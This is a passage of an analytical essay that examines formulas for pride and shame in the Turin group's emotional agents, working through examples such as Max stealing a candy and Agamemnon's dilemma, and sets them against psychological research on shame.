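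Battaglino and colleagues justify dividing by the cost by saying that effort reduces the intensity of goal-based emotions. This is plausible for joy, since a candy that takes all afternoon to get may hardly seem worth it. But the formula also divides pride and shame by the cost, and those emotions are about values. With honesty at 7 and a 0.9 chance of success, Max expects 3.15 of shame from a theft in two steps and only 1.05 from a theft in six. Most people would consider the carefully planned theft worse. They would also tend to be prouder of a good deed that took some effort, but in the formula, more effort lowers the expected pride.

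Multiplying by effort instead would not solve the problem. The 2012 version multiplied intensities by the number of steps in the plan, and the 2013 rules for emotions after the act also multiply by effort. Losses would then grow with effort, as they should, but so would gains. Max would prefer the longest way of asking for the candy, since a ten-step request would score five times as much as a two-step one. Ceccaldi and colleagues mention a "multiplicative relationship" between importance, effort and probability of success but give no formula, so their description does not establish how effort enters the score.

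### An agent that cannot do nothing

Under the 2013 selection procedure, an agent acts even if all its plans are bad. The procedure starts with no plan and the lowest possible score. It then goes through every plan for every goal and keeps the one with the highest score so far. At the end, it returns that plan, so the agent does nothing only if it has found no plans.

This contradicts the opening example in Battaglino and colleagues' paper, where Max goes without the candy if honesty matters more to him. Suppose honesty has a priority of 9 and the candy an importance of 8. The theft scores 0.45 × (8 − 9) = −0.45. The procedure still returns the theft because no other plan exists, so Max steals the candy. Nothing else in the model makes him drop the goal, since the prospect of shame is neither a success condition nor a failure condition.

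A designer can avoid the problem by writing a plan with no effects, as Battaglino and Damiano did with Tom's plan to let the matter go. Such a plan scores 0 and beats any plan that leads to a loss. But the designer has to remember to write one for every goal. If the cost is the number of actions, the plan also needs at least one action, such as "let it go", because otherwise the formula would divide by 0.

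### Shame as a reward

On the 2013 scales, which run from −1 to 1, a value's priority and *d*, the number for how much society shares it, can add up to less than zero. The formula then gives shame a negative intensity, which raises the plan's score because the score subtracts shame. Suppose honesty has a priority of −0.5 for Max and *d* is 0. Stealing, with a 0.9 chance of success and a cost of 2, then has a shame intensity of −0.225, which adds 0.225 to its score. Max would prefer stealing to an honest plan that worked equally well and took no more effort.

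A negative priority may be meant for villains who despise a principle and enjoy breaking it, but it fits poorly with the rest of the model, which treats every value as something to protect. If honesty were at stake, such a villain could adopt the moral goal of restoring it, and would then expect negative pride from doing so. Giving him a value of his own, such as defiance, would work better, because he could be proud of restoring it and ashamed of giving in. Battaglino and colleagues avoided the problem in the 2014 candy story by using a scale that starts at 0.

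The 2013 scales also set no range for the importance of goals, but shame can restrain an agent only if the designer measures goals and values in comparable units. The priority of a value and the number for how much society shares it can add up to at most 2. If a designer rated goals from 0 to 10 and Max had no better plan, he would steal a candy worth 3 even if honesty had the highest possible priority and everyone around him shared it.

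### Repairing the score

Three changes would correct most of these faults. The agent should weight each effect of a plan by that effect's own probability, subtract the cost instead of dividing by it, and always consider doing nothing as one of its plans. The score then becomes

$$\text{score}=\sum_i p_i\,w_i-\text{cost},$$

where *p* is the probability of an effect and *w* is its weight. The weight is positive for a goal gained or a value restored, and negative for a goal lost or a value violated. Priorities have to be zero or higher, as on the 2014 scale.

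The first change needs little new information, because the Turin agents' planning notation already gives each effect a probability. The published formula uses only the plan's overall chance of success, and the repaired one would also need the chance that each value ends up at stake.

The cost is more difficult, because the designer has to measure effort in the same units as goals and values. Suppose that each action costs 0.5 and that an attempted theft certainly violates honesty. The two formulas then give the following scores, which are comparable only within a column:

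| Plan | Published formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|
| Steal, honesty 7, chance of success 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.8 |
| Steal, honesty 7, chance of success 0.3 | 0.15 | −5.6 |
| Steal, honesty 1, chance of success 0.9 | 3.15 | 5.2 |
| Ask, chance of success 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Do nothing | No score | 0 |
| Gain 5 and violate 8, chance 0.9, one action | −2.7 | −4.0 |
| Gain 5 and violate 8, chance 0.3, three actions | −0.3 | −8.0 |

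Boo still asks, and Charlie still steals. The break-even rule hardly changes. Max now steals if the candy matters more than 2.5 times as much as honesty, instead of 2.25 times. If Boo cannot ask, she now goes without the candy, because doing nothing scores higher than stealing. Under the published formula, she would steal. The order is reversed for the plans in the last two rows, which each lead to a net loss. If the agent had to choose between them, it would take the one that was easier and more likely to work.

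Doing nothing needs its own list of effects, which the look-ahead examines like those of any other plan. The selection procedure could instead start with a best score of 0 rather than the lowest possible score, so that the agent acted only if some plan scored higher. That would work for Max but not for Wallace, because if Wallace does nothing, his cousin does not get the key, and Wallace has let him down much as if he had refused. With loyalty among its effects, doing nothing scores −8.5. Handing over the key scores −7.5 after the deduction for one action, so Wallace hands it over, and he no longer gains anything by walking around the garden first.

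The designer would still need to set the penalty for effort carefully. At 0.5 per action, the two steps of asking for a candy subtract 1 from the plan's score, which is little compared with the expected joy of 4. If the designer raised the penalty to 2.5 per action, asking would score −1, and Boo would not ask. Charlie would still steal, with a score of 1.2, because stealing is more likely to get him the candy and little shame is subtracted from his score. An agent that is reluctant to make an effort could therefore look more or less honest than it is, depending on which of its plans takes less work.

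## Conflicts between two values and the weight of other people's opinion

Max and Boo can ask for the candy without violating any value, but Agamemnon has to give up either his country's cause or his daughter Iphigenia's life. For cases like his, Battaglino and Damiano gave the 2012 version of the agent a test for recognising moral dilemmas and a way of choosing that takes other people's values into account.

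### Recognising a dilemma

The 2012 agent keeps two lists for each plan: the values the plan would restore and the values it would put at stake. Write $R_A$ and $S_A$ for plan A's two lists, and $R_B$ and $S_B$ for plan B's. The plans form a dilemma if

$$R_A\cap S_B\neq\varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad R_B\cap S_A\neq\varnothing.$$

Battaglino and Damiano call a conflict between two plans a chiasmus when each plan restores a value that the other violates, and carrying out either plan leaves the other with no chance of success. The name comes from the figure of speech that repeats its parts in reverse order.

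The condition about success separates a dilemma from a question of timing. Suppose that Mary and Tom both need Max's help this afternoon, and that he values loyalty to each of them. While he helps one he neglects the other, so the two loyalties conflict. But he can satisfy both by helping Mary first and Tom an hour later. Agamemnon faces a dilemma because he cannot save Iphigenia once he has sacrificed her.

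The difference also affects how much shame the agent expects. In the 2012 formula, each value has a probability, *l*, that the agent can restore it later, and the value's priority is multiplied by 1 − *l*. If honesty has a priority of 0.9 and Max is 80% sure that he can give the candy back, the priority counts as only 0.18 towards his shame. In a dilemma *l* is 0, so the agent expects the full amount. The discount makes some sense, since borrowing a candy is better than keeping it, but an agent that was certain of making amends would expect no shame for any theft. The 2013 formula has no discount for making amends.

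Whether a choice passes the test depends on how the designer encodes it. Wallace has to break faith with either his uncle or his cousin, which most people would call a dilemma. But in the earlier description of his choice, neither plan restores a value, so the lists do not cross. The 2012 agent might still recognise the dilemma, because it also monitors violations that it only expects. Once Wallace plans to hand over the key, honesty is at stake, and refusing would restore it. Once he considers refusing, loyalty is at stake, and handing over the key would restore it.

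### Agamemnon's two answers

In Battaglino and Damiano's example, Agamemnon gives his country a priority of 0.8 and his daughter's life a priority of 0.9. Each plan takes two actions and has a 0.5 chance of success. The 2012 formula multiplies by the number of steps (the 2013 one divides by the cost instead), so both plans have a factor of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Sacrificing Iphigenia brings 0.8 of pride and 0.9 of shame, for a score of −0.1. Rescuing her brings 0.9 of pride and 0.8 of shame, for a score of +0.1, so Agamemnon saves his daughter if he judges by his own values.

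Agamemnon would try to save his daughter even if the rescue had a 1% chance of success and the sacrifice were certain to get the fleet to Troy. The pride of one plan and the shame of the other come from the same value, so if one plan leads to a net gain, the other must lead to a net loss. The number of steps and the chance of success can change the size of the gain or loss, but not its sign. In a dilemma between two values, adding up pride and shame therefore gives the same answer as asking which value ranks higher.

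The agent then scores both plans again, this time counting the people who share its values. Each of them has a weight for how close the agent believes their relationship to be. Agamemnon's brother Menelaus has a weight of 1, Ulysses 0.5 and the fleet 0.3, and all of them share his love of country. The agent multiplies the priority of 0.8 by each weight and adds the results to its own priority:

$$0.8+(0.8\times 1)+(0.8\times 0.5)+(0.8\times 0.3)=2.24.$$

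Nobody on the list shares Agamemnon's concern for Iphigenia's life, so it stays at 0.9. The sacrifice now scores 2.24 − 0.9 = +1.34 and the rescue −1.34. (The paper's figure of 1.24 for the sacrifice is a subtraction error.) Agamemnon writes to tell his daughter to join him at Aulis.

In Euripides' play he then changes his mind and writes a second letter telling her to stay away. To reproduce this, Battaglino and Damiano remove the shared values from his beliefs, "following the story line". His letter has meanwhile raised the sacrifice's chance of success to 0.9. The last column below shows what would have happened if they had left the shared values in place:

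| Plan | Own values only | With shared values | After the letter, shared values removed | After the letter, shared values kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice Iphigenia | −0.1 | +1.34 | −0.18 | +2.41 |
| Rescue Iphigenia | +0.1 | −1.34 | +0.1 | −1.34 |

If the shared values are kept, Agamemnon goes through with the sacrifice. Nothing in the model makes him stop caring what Menelaus and the fleet think, so he changes his mind only because the modelers remove those values themselves. A rule could do this instead, for example by giving other people's values less weight when the agent is alone, but the model does not represent who is watching.

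### How little it takes to overturn a ranking

Agamemnon himself values his daughter only slightly more than his country. But his country outweighs his daughter once the weights of the people who share his love of country total more than 0.125. The fleet alone would be enough, and so would one acquaintance with a weight of 0.2.

The result also depends on whom the designer lists. In the play, Clytemnestra begs Agamemnon to spare her daughter Iphigenia, who wants to live for most of the play. If both women shared his concern for Iphigenia's life with a weight of 1, its priority would rise to 2.7 and he would rescue her. The designer could then reverse the result by listing the fleet's captains separately. Ten captains with a weight of 0.3 each would add 2.4 to the priority of his country, whereas the fleet as a single entry adds 0.24.

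The 2012 agent accounts for other people by multiplying its own priority for a value by its closeness to them. It does not record how much they care about the value, so Menelaus counts for 0.8 however much he loves Greece. Other people can therefore increase the weight of a value the agent already holds, but they cannot make it ashamed of breaking one to which it gives a priority of 0.

In the 2013 formula by Battaglino and colleagues, other people's opinion can outweigh the agent's own. The formula adds the agent's priority for a value to *d*, a number for how much its society shares that value. Suppose Boo gives honesty a priority of 0.7 and lives among people who are indifferent to it, so *d* is 0. Charlie gives honesty a priority of only 0.1 but lives where everyone shares it, so *d* is 1. Charlie's total is 1.1 and Boo's is 0.7, so he expects more shame than she does for the same theft.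 If Boo moved to a place where *d* was −0.7, her total would be 0 and she would expect no shame for stealing.

Shame can lead an agent of this kind to do what its neighbours value even when that goes against its own principles. This may improve Charlie's behaviour, since his neighbours have better principles than he does, but it leads Agamemnon to kill his daughter against his own judgement. The formula treats the two cases alike because it does not account for whether the agent or its society has the better values.

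This is less of a problem for a character in a play. Audiences know people who give in to pressure, and a tragedy about a king who never did would be dull. But Battaglino and colleagues also want such agents to serve as companions and counsellors, and an agent would be a poor counsellor if its principles changed depending on who was present.

The 2012 procedure at least makes the conflict visible, because it scores each plan once with the agent's own values and once with the shared ones. A designer could have the program report any case in which the two scores favour different plans. The 2013 formula adds *r* and *d*, so a plan's score no longer shows which of them determined the choice. Battaglino and Damiano remark that Iphigenia, who goes to her death for her country, decides differently from her father because her values differ from his. In their model, she could also have made that choice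 with exactly his values, by yielding to the fleet.

Battaglino and colleagues describe *d* as a measure of the admiration or reproach the agent receives from others. That would make it a forecast of how people will react, but the formula doesn't include the probability that anyone will find out. If Max steals the candy while Mary is on holiday and he is sure she will never miss it, *d* still counts in full. Battaglino and colleagues also write that an agent's values come mainly from its group or society. If so, society has already influenced *r*, and adding *d* counts that influence again.

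### Shame as a forecast of being devalued

Some psychologists think the function of human shame is to predict other people's reactions. According to the information threat theory, shame evolved as a defence against devaluation, which happens when people learn something bad about someone and then care less about that person's welfare. Our ancestors depended on others for food, care when ill and support in conflicts, so devaluation could be deadly. Those who could predict it could avoid acts whose benefits were not worth the lost goodwill.

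Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016), in *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, tested whether shame is strong and precise enough for this purpose. They wrote 29 short descriptions of acts, traits and circumstances, such as being ungenerous, taking bad care of one's children, having poor table manners or not knowing how to fire a gun. On scales from 1 to 7, one group of participants rated how negatively they would view someone of their own age and sex in each situation, and a different group rated how much shame they would feel in it.

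The researchers averaged the ratings for each description and compared the two sets of averages. The correlation was 0.69 among 118 participants in the United States, 0.79 among 155 in India and 0.67 among 165 in Israel, who rated 24 of the descriptions. A second study, with 200 Americans and 151 Indians, added sadness and anxiety. Shame again correlated strongly with the audience's ratings (0.79 and 0.82), while the correlations were weaker for anxiety (0.37 and 0.57) and sadness (0.23 and 0.36). So the pattern does not arise merely because people feel bad about bad things.

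These three countries share mass media, so their people might have learned from the same sources what to be ashamed of. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, therefore repeated the experiment with 899 people in 15 small communities, including Shuar forager-horticulturalists in Ecuador, herders in Tuva and farmers in Nepal. They used 12 descriptions, among them stealing from members of the community, being lazy and being ugly. The correlation between shame and the local audience's ratings averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. Neither distance nor similarity of language or religion explained how well the communities agreed with one another.

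*Cross-cultural invariances* and the 2016 study used descriptions that ranged from trivial to very discrediting, so a rough sense of good and bad might have produced much of the correlation between shame and devaluation. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* reports that shame still correlated with local devaluation within sets of acts that were about equally disgraceful, in both the United States and India.

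In *Cross-cultural invariances*, Sznycer and colleagues describe the decision that these forecasts inform in terms close to the Turin model's. The net benefit of stealing is what the thief gains minus the loss from other people's lower regard, and anticipated shame represents that loss. But they also say that shame should depend on the probability that others will find out, and this changes which plan has the greatest net benefit.

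In the candy example, with honesty at 7, the published formula gave stealing a score of 0.45 and asking a score of 2.0, so Max asked. If his shame counts only when Mary finds out, and the chance of this is 0.2, stealing scores (0.9 × 8 − 0.9 × 7 × 0.2) / 2 = 2.97, and Max steals. He asks only if the chance of discovery is above about 0.51. Such an agent can lower its expected shame either by behaving better or by hiding what it does. In a human example from Sznycer and colleagues, someone who felt shame but no guilt about infidelity might commit it and conceal it, whereas someone who also felt guilt might refrain.

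The information threat theory also suggests different weights from those of the 2012 agent, which weights others by closeness and so puts Menelaus first and the fleet last. Under the theory, people matter according to their ability to affect one's welfare, and Sznycer and colleagues predict more shame before more formidable audiences. A fleet of armed men who want to go to war would then count for much more than 0.3.

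Researchers disagree about whether human shame exists to make people conform. The anthropologist Daniel Fessler has argued that it does, because conforming to shared standards makes cooperation possible. Sznycer and colleagues argue instead that shame limits the damage from bad information about oneself, and that breaking a norm is only one source of such information. People can be ashamed of being ugly, for example, even though it breaks no norm. Sznycer and colleagues add that their experiments were not well suited to deciding between the two theories.

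### Shame before oneself

The opposing view is that shame depends on a person's own standards. *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions* traces shame to the judgement that one is a bad person, and a person can make that judgement without an audience. In Swissinfo's *Shame not unhealthy, philosophers say*, the philosopher Fabrice Teroni describes shame as the realisation that one has fallen seriously below one's expectations of oneself. He thinks this is true everywhere, although the circumstances that cause shame vary from place to place. People who hold this view can accept that ashamed people worry about what others think. In the version that Sznycer and colleagues quote, the worry results from shame rather than causing it.

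The correlations are weaker evidence that shame tracks other people's opinions than their size suggests. If most people in a village despise theft, they will think badly of a thief, and by their own standards they would also be ashamed of stealing. Their ratings of shame and devaluation would then match even if nobody considered the neighbours' opinions when rating their own shame. Across the 15 communities, shame also had an average correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of people in the other communities, whose opinions could hardly have mattered to the participants. Sznycer and colleagues explain this by a human tendency to value the same things, but someone who thinks shame follows personal standards could give much the same explanation.

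Cases in which a person's own verdict differs from other people's would provide better evidence. A follow-up to the 2016 study partly did this by using situations that Americans and Indians judge differently. Shame no longer tracked the foreign audience's ratings when these were uncorrelated with the local ones. This rules out a single universal list of shameful things, but people's own standards could vary between countries in the same way as the audiences' ratings.

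Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018), in *The true trigger of shame*, tested the two theories more directly and concluded that devaluation is enough to cause shame, even without wrongdoing. This goes against both the Turin model and the theory of personal standards. If Mary wrongly accused Max of stealing her candy and everybody believed her, he might well feel ashamed. In the model, he would feel no shame, because his own action made no violation condition true.

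More recent work supports the other side. Tracy and Ibasco (2026) found that participants who fell below expectations felt more shame or guilt than those who met or exceeded them. The difference was specific to shame and guilt, compared with other negative emotions. This fits Teroni's description, although people may get their expectations of themselves from others.

Sznycer (2019) suggests how both could be right. He treats self-evaluation as people's way of dealing with how others value them. A person who checks an act against her own standards gets a quick estimate of how it would look to others, even if she has no audience in mind. This would explain why shame can feel private and still match public opinion so well.

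If he is right, the sum *r* + *d* in the 2013 formula is hard to defend as a model of human shame. The priority *r* would already be partly an estimate of how other people will react, so adding *d* would count that estimate twice. A designer who wanted an agent to have a conscience would do better to keep the two numbers separate and decide how much weight to give each.

### An agent with two images to protect

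*Exploring the Relationship Between Emotions and Norms in Decision-Making Processes* (Taverner, Cordova and colleagues, 2024) separates an agent's self-image from its social image. The paper's belief-desire-intention agent decides whether to obey a norm, and does not weigh values. It considers its self-image, which depends on the pride or guilt it expects to feel; its social image, which depends on the gratitude or disgust it expects from others; and the utility, or practical benefit, of obeying or violating the norm.

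Each norm has a name, a condition that activates it, the actions it covers, a reward and a sanction. Taverner and colleagues deal only with prohibitions. In their example, the norm forbids accelerating beyond 60 kilometres per hour, becomes active in a zone with that limit, and has a reward of 0 and a sanction of 1.

The agent also keeps five pieces of emotional information. One is its current mood, a number from −1 (displeasure) to 1 (pleasure), with calm around 0. Two describe how strongly it tends to feel pride and guilt. The last two count the positive and negative emotions it has perceived in others as a result of certain actions.

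The agent first perceives its surroundings, updates its beliefs and these records, and forms a plan. Before each action in the plan, it checks which norms are active, predicts the effects on its self-image and social image, and calculates one score for obeying the norm and one for violating it. If violating scores higher, it carries out the action. Otherwise it discards the whole plan. It then perceives its surroundings again and updates its beliefs and its mood.

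Let *m* be the agent's mood, $t_p$ its tendency to pride and $t_g$ its tendency to guilt. The self-image part of the score is

$$\text{obey: }(m+t_p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{violate: }1-(m+t_g)^2.$$

To calculate the social-image figure for obeying, the agent divides the average number of positive reactions per cycle by the number of other agents. It calculates the figure for violating in the same way, using negative reactions. The agent then multiplies self-image, social image and utility by the importance it attaches to each, and adds the results.

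In the worked example, five agents share the road. AgentA feels both pride and guilt strongly and gives weights of 0.75 to its self-image, 0.9 to its social image and 0.5 to utility. AgentB feels pride strongly but hardly any guilt, and its weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Speeding has a utility of 0.75 for both, and obeying the limit a utility of 0.25. The weighted parts come to:

| | AgentA obeys | AgentA speeds | AgentB obeys | AgentB speeds |
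|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image | 1.688 | −0.938 | 0.225 | 0.064 |
| Social image | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Utility | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Total | 2.113 | −0.188 | 0.383 | 0.481 |

AgentA keeps to the limit and AgentB speeds. The separate rows show why, which the 2013 Turin score could not. AgentA obeys because of its self-image, which combines the pride it expects from obeying with the guilt it expects from speeding. Its social image slightly favours speeding.

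That last result comes from a mistake in the formula. Taverner and colleagues intend other agents' disgust to discourage violations, but the formula adds it to the score for violating the norm, so the more disgust the agent has met with, the more attractive the violation becomes.

The example has a second slip, which makes the first look less serious. Taverner and colleagues give AgentA a calm mood of 0 but use 0.5 in the calculation. With a mood of 0, AgentA still obeys the speed limit, scoring 1.175 for obeying and 0.75 for speeding, and AgentB still speeds. But if all four of the other agents reacted to AgentA with disgust in every cycle, its score for speeding would rise to 1.275. AgentA, the most conscientious driver in the example, would then break the limit because the others were disgusted by speeding. Subtracting the disgust instead would lower the score to −0.525. This correction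 would not change the choices in the published example, although AgentB, with a mood of 0.5, would prefer speeding by only about 0.01.

Even with the sign corrected, the agent learns its social image from reactions it has already received. A newcomer has received none, so the formula would divide by 0. People do not seem to have this limitation. Sznycer and colleagues stress that shame has to predict devaluation before an act and without feedback, and their participants predicted it for situations many of them had probably never been in.

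Taverner and colleagues also discuss how someone who keeps seeing others react to an act may adopt the norm as a private one that she imposes on herself, rather than only using their reactions to predict future ones. Their agent does not learn in this way. Other agents' disgust changes its social image but not its tendency to feel guilt. If it did, public opinion could gradually shape its conscience, and the designer would need to decide whose reactions it should learn from.

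The agent also doesn't distinguish important norms from trivial ones, as Taverner and colleagues acknowledge. It calculates pride and guilt from its mood and general tendencies, so AgentA expects as much guilt for driving slightly too fast as for driving into a crowd. They suggest that future versions should consider how much a norm matters to the agent and to its society. The Turin papers already have numbers for both, *r* and *d*. An agent could use *r* for its self-image and *d* for its social image, and a designer who wanted it to follow its own conscience could set the weight of its social image to 0.

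## What pride and shame do after the act

Max only predicts his feelings when he chooses, and the program generates the emotions after he acts. In the 2013 version, these emotions only give him something to express. In 2015, the Turin group proposed rules that would let shame change his values, under which one theft could make him more likely to steal again.

### The second appraisal

In Battaglino and colleagues' model, the agent looks at the world again after an action and updates its beliefs. It records every change that affects one of its goals or values, along with the action that caused it. These records determine its emotions. The agent feels joy if a private goal's success condition has become true and distress if its failure condition has. A change to a value brings pride or shame if the agent caused it, and admiration or reproach if someone else did.

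When the agent does not know what caused a change, the record contains no action. If Mary finds her candy gone and has no idea why, she may be distressed, but she cannot reproach anyone until she learns that Max took it.

The rule for distress does not cover every failed plan, because a plan can fail without making the goal's failure condition true. If Mary turns Boo down but Boo thinks she can still get a candy somewhere else, she feels no distress under the rule. Battaglino and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles such cases poorly. The model cannot distinguish a failed goal from one that the agent missed through an accident or a mistake, although people might feel frustrated by a mistake in a way they would not by bad luck.

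Gratification combines joy and pride, and remorse combines distress and shame. Like anger, each is as strong as its two component emotions together. Max feels gratification when he stops a robber from taking his wallet. He feels remorse after stealing Mary's candy, because she then refuses to have dinner with him.

The 2013 paper describes remorse in two incompatible ways. In its table of rules, remorse arises when the agent has achieved a goal and put a value at stake. In the text, the agent must have lost a goal, as Max lost his dinner. The text is almost certainly right, since an agent that got everything it wanted has no distress to add to its shame. But this definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of remorse, because a thief who is sorry for what he did but lost nothing by it feels only shame in the model. The difference matters in the 2015 rules, which treat shame and remorse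 very differently.

### Stronger feelings than the agent expected

The formulas for these emotions leave out the probability of success, which makes sense because the agent now knows the outcome. They also multiply by the plan's cost, *E*, whereas the formulas for expected emotions divide by it:

$$\text{joy}=I\times E \qquad\qquad \text{shame}=(r+I+d)\times E$$

The formula for shame includes *I*, the importance of a moral goal, but the paper's text leaves it out. Leaving it out seems better, because Max has no goal of restoring honesty until he has been dishonest. The figures below omit both *I* and *d* from shame. They assume that the candy is worth 8, honesty has a priority of 7, and the theft has a 0.9 chance of success.

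| Theft | Expected joy | Joy afterwards | Expected shame | Shame afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 3.6 | 16 | 3.15 | 14 |
| Six actions | 1.2 | 48 | 1.05 | 42 |

Max expects a six-step theft to be a third as shameful as a two-step one, but it turns out to be three times as shameful. The mismatch comes from the formulas, so it would remain even if he knew everything about Mary and her candy.

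This treatment of joy has some merit, since a candy that hardly seemed worth the effort may feel like a triumph afterwards. But "expected joy" then measures how appealing a plan is and does not forecast how glad the agent will be. The treatment of shame is hard to defend. If elaborate thefts really are more shameful, an agent that foresees its shame should be more reluctant to commit them. Max also cannot learn from experience, because no rule compares what he felt with what he expected.

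### Rules for coping

Battaglino and colleagues planned to add a mood that would affect the agent's later behaviour. The next step they published was a set of rules for coping, meaning a change in beliefs, goals or values that reduces a bad feeling. Earlier agents coped by giving a goal less importance, revising their expectations or dropping an intention. In *Coping with Moral Emotions*, Battaglino and Damiano (2015) also let the agent change its values.

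Battaglino and Damiano base their rules on the work of the psychologist Ira Roseman. According to *Dealing with Controversy* (2024), in his theory each emotion is an instance of one of four general strategies: attack, contact, distance and reject. Battaglino and Damiano use distance, so their agent moves away from whatever is causing the bad feeling.

| Emotion | When it arises | How the agent copes |
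|---|---|---|
| Distress | A goal has failed | Gives the goal less importance |
| Fear | The current plan will probably fail | Drops the plan |
| Shame | Its own action puts a value at stake | Lowers the value's priority and continues the plan |
| Reproach | Another agent's action puts a value at stake | Adopts a goal of keeping away from that agent |
| Anger | Another agent's action puts a value at stake and ruins a goal | Adopts goals of keeping away and of recovering what it lost |
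| Remorse | Its own action puts a value at stake and ruins a goal | Adopts goals of restoring the value and recovering what it lost |

An agent that is ashamed of what it is doing could stop doing it or care less about the value it is violating. The rule for shame makes the agent care less about the value, while the rule for remorse makes it care more, although Battaglino and Damiano describe all their strategies as ways of taking distance.

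Whether Max makes amends therefore depends on how the theft turned out for him. If Mary finds out and cancels dinner, he feels remorse and tries to put things right, but if she never notices, he feels only shame, finishes the candy and cares less about honesty from then on. A parent might hope for the opposite, since only the child can correct himself when no one else knows what he did.

The rule for shame may apply even to the caught thief. Remorse contains shame, so his situation meets the conditions for both rules, and Battaglino and Damiano do not explain which takes precedence. If both apply, Max sets out to restore honesty while caring less about it. He would also expect less pride from making amends, because the pride he expects depends on how much he cares about honesty.

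### How one theft leads to others

Suppose honesty has a priority of 4 for Max. By the break-even rule, he steals if the candy is more than 2.25 times as important to him as honesty, which means an importance above 9. On an ordinary day he gives the candy an 8, so he asks for it. One day he misses lunch and is hungry enough to give it a 10. Stealing now scores 2.7 and asking scores 2.5, so he steals.

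Battaglino and Damiano do not specify how far shame lowers a priority. Suppose that it takes off one point each time. The next day, Max has had lunch and the candy is back to 8:

| Priority of honesty | Steals if the candy is worth more than | Score for stealing, candy worth 8 | Score for asking, candy worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (before the first theft) | 9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
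| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.15 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Because he stole on one unusually hungry afternoon, he now steals on an ordinary day too. This new theft lowers his honesty to 2, and two more lower it to 0. From then on he steals whenever he wants a candy at all, and feels no shame.

A gentler rule would slow the decline but not reverse it. If shame cut the priority by a quarter each time, honesty would fall from 4 to 3, then 2.25, then about 1.7. It would never reach 0, but Max would still steal on every ordinary day after the first theft. Using the repaired score instead of the published one would not prevent the decline either, because the changing priority causes it. Under the repaired score, with honesty at 3.9, Max would ask at 8 and steal at 10. After a cut to 2.9, he would steal at 8 too.

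The rules cover only bad feelings, and none of them raises a priority, so Max cannot rebuild his honesty by spending a month asking politely for candy. The rule for distress might incidentally help a little. If Mary's refusal ends his hopes of getting a candy, he copes by wanting it less, and he is then less tempted to steal it.

Stealing candy also makes Max more willing to lie to Mary or copy her homework, because honesty has a single priority that applies to all its violation conditions.

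Many good plots follow someone who gets used to doing wrong, but the values of a counsellor built this way would depend on its past actions as well as its designer's choices. Battaglino and Damiano had not yet built the rules into a working agent. They note that an implementation would have to balance the changes coping brings against the stability of the agent's behaviour.

### What ashamed and guilty people do

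The rule for shame resembles a long-standing view of people, in which guilt is the moral emotion and shame the ugly one. In Miceli and Castelfranchi's summary of the findings behind this view, guilt leads people to apologise and make amends, whereas shame leads them to withdraw, escape and become hostile.

*The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* reviews studies in which toddlers broke an experimenter's favourite toy. Some avoided the experimenter and rarely confessed or tried to mend the toy, and these children later helped less in an unrelated situation. However, the studies had no control conditions, so shyness rather than shame might explain why these children avoided the experimenter and helped less.

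*Two Faces of Shame* followed 476 adult jail inmates, who were first assessed soon after they entered jail. The researchers interviewed 332 of them a year after release and obtained arrest records for 446. Inmates who were prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Inmates who were prone to shame tended to blame other people, and those who did so reoffended more. But when the analysis accounted for this blaming, proneness to shame was associated with less reoffending. The study measured lasting tendencies and did not manipulate them, so it cannot establish that shame caused either outcome.

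A person's tendency to feel ashamed may also be a poor predictor of what one episode of shame does. De Hooge (2014), in *The General Sociometer Shame*, argues that people who are ashamed all the time may give up trying to do anything about it. She also criticises the most widely used questionnaire for shame-proneness. One of its items describes a mistake at work for which a colleague gets the blame, and the answer that counts as shame is to keep quiet and avoid the colleague. Because the questionnaire counts withdrawal as shame, it will link the two whatever shame really does. A newer questionnaire measures withdrawal and feeling bad about oneself separately. People who score high on withdrawal behave less ethically, while those who score high on feeling bad about themselves behave more ethically.

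De Hooge also criticizes how researchers have compared shame with guilt. In one earlier study, participants who recalled a shameful experience said they had wanted to make amends more than to hide. The researchers still concluded that shame makes people hide, because participants who recalled guilt had wanted to hide less.

De Hooge and her colleagues therefore compared shame with a neutral state. In most of their studies of generosity, participants had ten coins, each worth 50 cents to themselves and a euro to a partner, and decided how many to give away. In one experiment, students first imagined giving either a disastrous presentation or an ordinary one. Students whom the researchers had classed as self-interested gave 6.2 coins on average if the partner had seen the disastrous presentation, compared with 4.5 after an ordinary one. Shame had no such effect when the partner had not seen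 the presentation, or among students classed as cooperative.

In *The social side of shame*, de Hooge, Breugelmans and colleagues report two studies, with 148 and 133 participants, in which people who felt ashamed preferred being with others to being alone. People who felt guilty did not show this preference.

How people respond to shame seems to depend most on whether they think the damage can be undone. According to *A functionalist account of shame-induced behaviour* (2011), shame mainly makes people want to restore their damaged view of themselves, but this wish weakens if restoring it looks risky or difficult. The wish to protect themselves from further harm does not change with the situation, so it remains even when repair looks hopeless.

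A meta-analysis of 90 samples with 12,364 people, *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?* (2015), found the same pattern. It examined whether shame went with constructive responses such as helping others or improving oneself, and expressed the strength of the link as *g*, a standardised effect size. The link was positive when people could more easily repair the failure (0.47) and negative when they could not (−0.34). A smaller analysis of 42 samples compared shame with guilt:

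| | Shame | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Failure easier to repair | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Failure harder to repair | −0.08 | 0.27 |

By these figures, shame is as constructive as guilt when the harm can be repaired. A stolen candy is easy to replace, so a person in Max's position would probably be more inclined to buy Mary another one than the 2015 rule suggests. The rule describes people better when they cannot repair the harm they did.

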